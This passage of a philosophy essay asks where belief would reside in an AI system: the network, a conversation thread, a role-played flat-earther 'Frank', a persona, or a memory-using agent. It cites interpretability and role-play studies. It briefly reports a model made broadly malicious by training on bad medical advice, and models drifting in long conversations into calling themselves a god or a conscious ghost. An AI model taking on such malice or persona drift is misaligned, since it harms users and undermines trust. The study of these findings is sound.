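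Someone who favours behavioural accounts could therefore concede that the right behaviour is enough for belief unless it comes from recorded answers. This gives up the claim that inner workings never matter, but it is still far from a vehicle account. Block requires no more than this. He would accept that Martians who behaved as we do were intelligent even if their minds processed information very differently, and he rules out only certain ways of producing the behaviour. He says his machine lacks the necessary "richness", which may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't say exactly what it is.

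This doesn't require a separate vehicle for each belief. The small network that learned that dogs have fur had no separate representation of each fact, though its answers didn't come from a list either. It was much too simple to count as intelligent, but a far larger network could store its knowledge in the same way and still be rich in Block's sense.

Block's machine, by contrast, has many separate stored items. It may hold "New Orleans is in Louisiana" in billions of recorded conversations. But if the programmers changed Louisiana to Texas in one of them, the others would stay the same, including those about which state's taxes a New Orleans resident pays. The machine has no internal state that it uses to answer both where New Orleans is and which state taxes its residents. A single map could serve that purpose, as could a sentence in a belief box or a pattern spread across millions of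 weights.

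## Which part of an AI system would be the believer?

Suppose a company instructs a language model to play Frank, a sailor who is certain that the earth is flat. A user asks whether a ship could sail west from Lisbon and return from the east, and the model answers that no ship can climb back over the edge. If this answer expresses a belief, the believer might be the trained network, this particular conversation, or Frank. If the company has built a language agent around the model, the believer might also be the whole agent.

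On a vehicle account, these candidates would have different beliefs, stored in different places, and would change their minds in different ways:

| Candidate | Where its beliefs would be | What would count as changing its mind |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | In the weights | Further training |
| One running conversation | In the activations so far, together with the weights | A lasting change in its later activations and answers, in response to evidence |
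| Frank | In whatever activations control what Frank says | Frank accepts that the earth is round while the model goes on playing him |
| A language agent | In its memory files, as well as the weights and activations | A change to the files that alters its later plans |

### A network that can play anyone

The instruction to play Frank doesn't change any weights, so it can't give the network a new standing belief. But the network is an odd candidate for a believer, because it can't learn even a user's name from a conversation, and at any moment it may be generating the claim that the earth is flat in one conversation and the claim that it is round in another.

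In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a way to describe this behaviour without saying that the network contradicts itself. They compared a chatbot to an actor playing a character, and the helpful assistant that most users meet is one such character. In a more careful version, the network keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the text grows. If the instruction only mentions someone with a strange belief about the earth, one run might produce a flat-earther and another a man who thinks the earth is hollow.

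Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) accepts that a simple chatbot can usefully be described as playing the part of something with beliefs, but warns against taking talk of the chatbot's own beliefs too seriously. Such a chatbot can't check its words against the world and correct them. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) gives the example that it can't walk over to a pot and see whether there is water in it. Shanahan thinks caution becomes gradually less necessary as systems gain abilities such as seeing through a camera or moving a robot's arms. Many models can now search the web and run code, so his objection applies to fewer systems than it once did.

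The comparison with an actor is also imperfect, because an actor has beliefs of her own. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three accounts of what happens when a model takes on a character. The model might have the character's mental states, simulate the character, or generate a fictional character as a novelist does. The paper defends the last account for the usual assistant character, partly because it is hard to see how training would give a model the character's mental states. On this account, Frank is no more a believer than a flat-earther in a novel. This leaves open whether the network has beliefs of its own.

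### What a role changes inside the network

If the network is like an actor, it should keep representing the earth as round while it plays Frank. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a similar test, in which Llama 3.3 70B played ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light waves travel through an invisible "aether". When the model was only instructed to play a character, it named that character every time the researchers asked who it was. Yet truth probes on the model scored the character's false beliefs about as low as other false statements.

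Training on 300 answers written in character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When the researchers said that many experts disagreed, the trained models stood by the false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for truths that the character would also have accepted. The models often backed down while staying in character.

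More thorough training, in which the model also learned to describe itself as the character, raised the scores by 0.12 and the rate of standing firm to 62%. The largest shift came from training the model on bad medical advice, with no historical character involved. This training made it malicious on many other subjects too, and its scores for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them rose by 0.28. So an instruction to play Frank would probably leave the network's representation of a round earth in place, but training could change it.

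A long conversation may also change which answers a model represents as factual. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B. They looked for a direction in the model's representations that separated factual from non-factual answers even when the prompt told it to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. They then gave the model a conversation in which an AI praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, false answers about chakras lay on the "factual" side. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general science fell only from 99% to 95%.

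The direction also flipped back and forth during a scripted debate in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, but it hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs. The debate supports their conclusion, since nobody would say that a person who argued each side in turn had changed her mind with every speech. But if the probe readings depend on the role, researchers can't rely on them to find out what the network believes apart from it.

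These results don't necessarily conflict. The study of historical figures mostly read the model's activations while it processed a bare statement from a user, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read them while the model answered, often after a long exchange. A short instruction to play Frank may therefore have less effect than a long conversation as Frank.

### Keeping track of what Carla believes

A network can also represent the earth as flat because it is keeping track of what someone else believes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this in very simple stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other has done. The model should answer that Carla believes the cup contains coffee, and that Bob's belief about the cup is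 unknown. It answered 95.7% of such questions correctly.

The mechanism resembles a cloakroom, where the attendant pins one half of a ticket to a coat, gives the other half to the owner, and later finds the coat by matching the halves. In the network, it works like this:

1. The network marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
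2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup beside the mark for the drink.
3. The question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" produces new copies of the marks for Carla and the cup. Attention matches them with the stored copies and brings back the mark "second drink".
4. Attention matches that mark with the one stored at "coffee" and brings back the word itself.

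Prakash and colleagues call each matching step a *lookback*. They tested their account on pairs of stories. In the story paired with the one above, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the activations at the end of the question in this second story into the same position in the original.

When they copied activations from between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". Carla doesn't have beer in either story, but the lookback account predicts this answer. Her drink comes first in the second story, so the copied activations carried the mark "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. Activations from beyond layer 56 already carried the word itself, so copying them made the model answer "tea". At the best layers, both predictions held in almost all 80 samples. The mark occupied only about 20 of the 8,192 dimensions, and the word about 33.

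Other stories included a sentence establishing that Bob could see what Carla was doing. The model answered 99% of questions about these stories correctly, using a further lookback to add information about Carla to its representation of what Bob knew. Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what information this step carried.

These states are definite, and the network plainly uses them, but they don't show that the network believes there is coffee in a cup. "Carla believes the cup contains coffee" is a different proposition from "the cup contains coffee", and the first could be true even if the cup were empty. Similarly, a network could represent, or even believe, that Frank thinks the earth is flat without believing that the earth is flat.

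Frank is a harder case than Carla because his supposed belief controls what the model writes in the first person. If the user asks Frank to tell the story of a voyage west from Lisbon, the model might have him announce that he is nearing the edge, and then have him arrive home from the east, baffled. The events of the story would then fit a round earth, even though Frank talks as if it were flat. If the model itself believed that the earth was flat, we would expect this to affect the events as well as what Frank says, unless the model was deliberately writing fantasy.

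### One conversation on several machines

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system *quasi-believes* something if it meets the interpretationist's test for believing it. He uses the test only to define this term, and leaves open whether chatbots have real beliefs. Quasi-beliefs are easy to have, as he admits, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout. The term lets him ask which thing has the quasi-beliefs that a user seems to encounter.

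Chalmers rejects the network because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently from one conversation to another. A particular computer isn't a suitable candidate either, because a company may process one of Frank's replies in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine serves many users at once. A better candidate is a *virtual instance*, which is the network running in one conversation, on whatever hardware. But the company might switch to a different network halfway through the conversation, and the user would still seem to be talking to Frank.

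Chalmers therefore prefers a *thread*, a series of instances, each of which inherits the conversation's history from the one before. He compares threads to the workers in the television series *Severance*, who can't remember their home lives at work or their work at home. If memory is what makes someone the same person over time, each worker's body houses two people. Similarly, one network could support many threads.

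A thread can change its mind in a way that a network can't. If a user points out to Frank that it is night in Sydney when it is noon in Lisbon, his later answers might change. But *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that a single prompt can also reverse a thread's quasi-beliefs immediately. If the user tells the model to stop playing Frank, it will say that the earth is round, although it has received no new evidence. One could reply that the thread quasi-believed this all along and was only pretending otherwise, just as an actor doesn't change her opinions when she leaves the stage. This reply is plausible for Frank, though his words alone can't confirm it.

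Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because a different data centre may handle each step of a conversation and only a written record connects the steps (quoted in Keeling and Street, 2026, *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*). Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that this overlooks the activations. As the network processes each token, it saves lists of numbers that its attention mechanism can use later. By the 101st token of a conversation, a prediction by Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens.

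Some of the information these links carry isn't in the written text. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" appeared before Claude began writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If the conversation moved to another machine partway through that line, the new machine would normally recompute the activations from the text. With the same weights, it would recover almost exactly the same activations, including the plan to end with "rabbit". A different network might end the line with "habit" instead.

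Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches networks contains two minds in succession, so they prefer virtual instances to threads. Their argument is a good one for a vehicle theorist, since the switch replaces every candidate vehicle at once. It is weaker against Chalmers's account of quasi-beliefs, which depend only on behaviour. If the new network plays Frank just as the old one did, the thread's quasi-beliefs stay the same.

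### Could Frank have beliefs of his own?

Keeling and Street disagree with Birch about where the character is. They think characters arise from the exchange between a user and one or more networks, as each side models what the other thinks and will do, so a character needn't be inside any particular network. They argue that it is at least plausible that characters have beliefs. They apply Dennett's interpretationism, arguing that attributing beliefs to a character predicts the conversation more efficiently than a lower-level description would.

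Keeling and Street compare chatbots with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Anyone who knows that the queen dislikes bards can predict that she will snap at Cadenza. But they deny that the queen has a mind, because a simpler explanation involves only two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, rather than four. They think conversations with chatbots are different. They reject both the idea that the user is simply pretending alone and the idea that a network with a mind is playing a character without one.

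Frank seems more like the Ruthless Queen. If we suppose that a single believer thinks the earth is round and is playing a flat-earther, we can predict both what Frank says and what the model will say when the user asks it to drop the role. Attributing a separate mind to Frank adds nothing to these predictions. The argument for attributing beliefs to a character is stronger for the default assistant, because it isn't obvious that anyone else is playing it.

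Beckmann and Butlin draw a related distinction between shallow roles and *personas*, which are stable sets of dispositions that can recur in many conversations. The assistant is the clearest example of a persona. In one study of 275 roles, the main difference in a model's activations was between roles close to the assistant, such as teachers and librarians, and roles such as ghosts and demons.

Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. When they asked it who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. After they shifted the saved activations from its earlier replies towards the assistant, leaving the text unchanged, it called itself a language model all ten times. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a persona has its own vehicles that carry it from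 one reply to the next.

If each persona is a separate mind, then when a conversation drifts from the assistant to the "ghost", one believer replaces another, rather than a single believer changing its mind about being conscious. The drawback is that the new believer would start with access to everything the old one had represented. In the comparable human case, most people think Phineas Gage was the same man with a changed personality after an iron rod went through his brain, although his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between these views. On either view, a Frank created by a short instruction is probably a role the assistant plays rather than a separate believer.

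### Frank keeps a diary

A language agent is a more promising case for Frank, because it can store "The earth is flat" as a sentence and act on it for months. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that such sentences can be beliefs. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident was a program that combined GPT-3.5 with a memory written in English. One resident had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and went around town inviting others and asking what activities they would like.

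Suppose Frank lived in Smallville, and his designer had written "The earth is flat and has an edge" in his memory. One cycle might go like this:

1. *Store.* Frank meets Maria, who mentions a boat trip. The program adds a sentence to his memory: "Maria is sailing west on Saturday."
2. *Retrieve.* The memory is too long to use all at once, so the program has the language model rate how important and relevant each entry is. It selects the sentence about Maria and the one about the earth's edge.
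3. *Plan.* The program puts both sentences into a prompt with Frank's goals, which include keeping his friends safe. The model writes "Warn Maria before Saturday", and the program stores this plan too.
4. *Act.* Frank finds Maria and warns her. Her reply becomes a new observation, and the cycle starts again.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the stored sentences have all three properties that Fodor required of beliefs, including being true or false and causing behaviour. The agent even has a language of thought, English. The case for vehicles is more direct than it is for a bare network, because an engineer can find the sentence about the earth without a probe and delete it without changing the others.

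If an AI agent and the network inside it are different believers, Frank the agent could believe that the earth is flat while his network represents it as round, and this need not be a contradiction. Similarly, a company can base its plans on a forecast that the employee carrying them out thinks is wrong.

### Is a notebook a mind?

The sentences in Frank's memory may mean nothing apart from what human readers take them to mean. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that what chatbots write is literally meaningless and has meaning only within a kind of make-believe that users take part in. If so, the sentence about Maria's trip, which the model wrote, isn't really true or false. The sentence about the earth's edge does have an ordinary meaning, because a person wrote it, but so does a sentence in a library book, and the book doesn't believe what is written in it.

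However, the memory doesn't need human readers. The program could keep the diary in a secret code and decode each entry just before giving it to the network. Frank would still warn Maria, even though no person could read the diary. The sentences can mean something to the agent if the network's activations represent the earth and its edge; otherwise, the diary is just a set of marks that triggers other marks. Either way, the diary needs the network to read it, whereas Fodor's inner sentences were supposed to work without a reader, so the agent's written beliefs can't be its most basic representations.

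A second difficulty is that the diary doesn't clearly separate belief from desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent believes something if its memory contains a sentence stating it, and desires something if its memory contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". But the second kind of sentence is also a statement, so by the same test the agent *believes* that it has the desire. The program could instead separate the two attitudes by their roles, as Fodor did. Smallville's program did this to some extent, because it used goals differently in planning. A designer would have to make sure that the program treated the two kinds of sentence differently and didn't just label them differently.

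We also don't know how reliably the agent would act on what it has stored. Suppose Maria asks Frank for the quickest flight from Sydney to Santiago. The program may not retrieve the sentence about the flat earth, and the network may suggest a route across the South Pacific. That route is correct on a globe, but on the usual flat-earth map, centred on the North Pole, a straight line between the two cities crosses North America. People are inconsistent too, so one such failure wouldn't show that Frank lacked the belief. But if he treated the earth as round whenever he wasn't talking about its shape, the stored sentence would be closer to a line in his script than to a belief.

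The network also supplies most of what the agent relies on, including the assumption that people can drown, which nobody wrote in the diary. Not all of Frank's thinking is in English, even if his notes are.

Changing Frank's mind is complicated for similar reasons. Maria might persuade him that the earth is round, but if the program records only that they talked about geography, he may believe it is flat again the next morning. An engineer could also delete the stored sentence saying the earth is flat, but then Frank would lose the belief without being given a reason to abandon it. For the agent to change its mind as people do, the evidence has to alter what the program stores, and the change has to affect later plans.

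Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that something a person has written down can count as one of their beliefs. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. They required that he always have the notebook with him, consult it easily and trust what he has written in it. Critics answer that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook.

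The believer would be Otto together with his notebook, or Frank's whole program, including the network that reads the diary. Nobody in this debate thinks the notebook by itself believes anything. Smallville's agents arguably meet the conditions on access better than Otto does, since the program consults their memories automatically. It is more doubtful that they meet the condition on trust, because a network that represents the earth as round may use the sentence in Frank's diary as an actor uses a script, without taking it to be true.

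The company could test how much Frank's belief depends on the network by replacing the network and keeping the diary. Suppose the old network had only role-played Frank's belief, while training had led the new one to represent the earth as flat on every subject where its shape matters. The new Frank would plan flights by the flat-earth map and would be harder to talk out of his opinion, even though his diary was unchanged. The sentence "The earth is flat" in the diary is therefore at most part of the vehicle of his belief, and the rest would have to be in the network that processes it.
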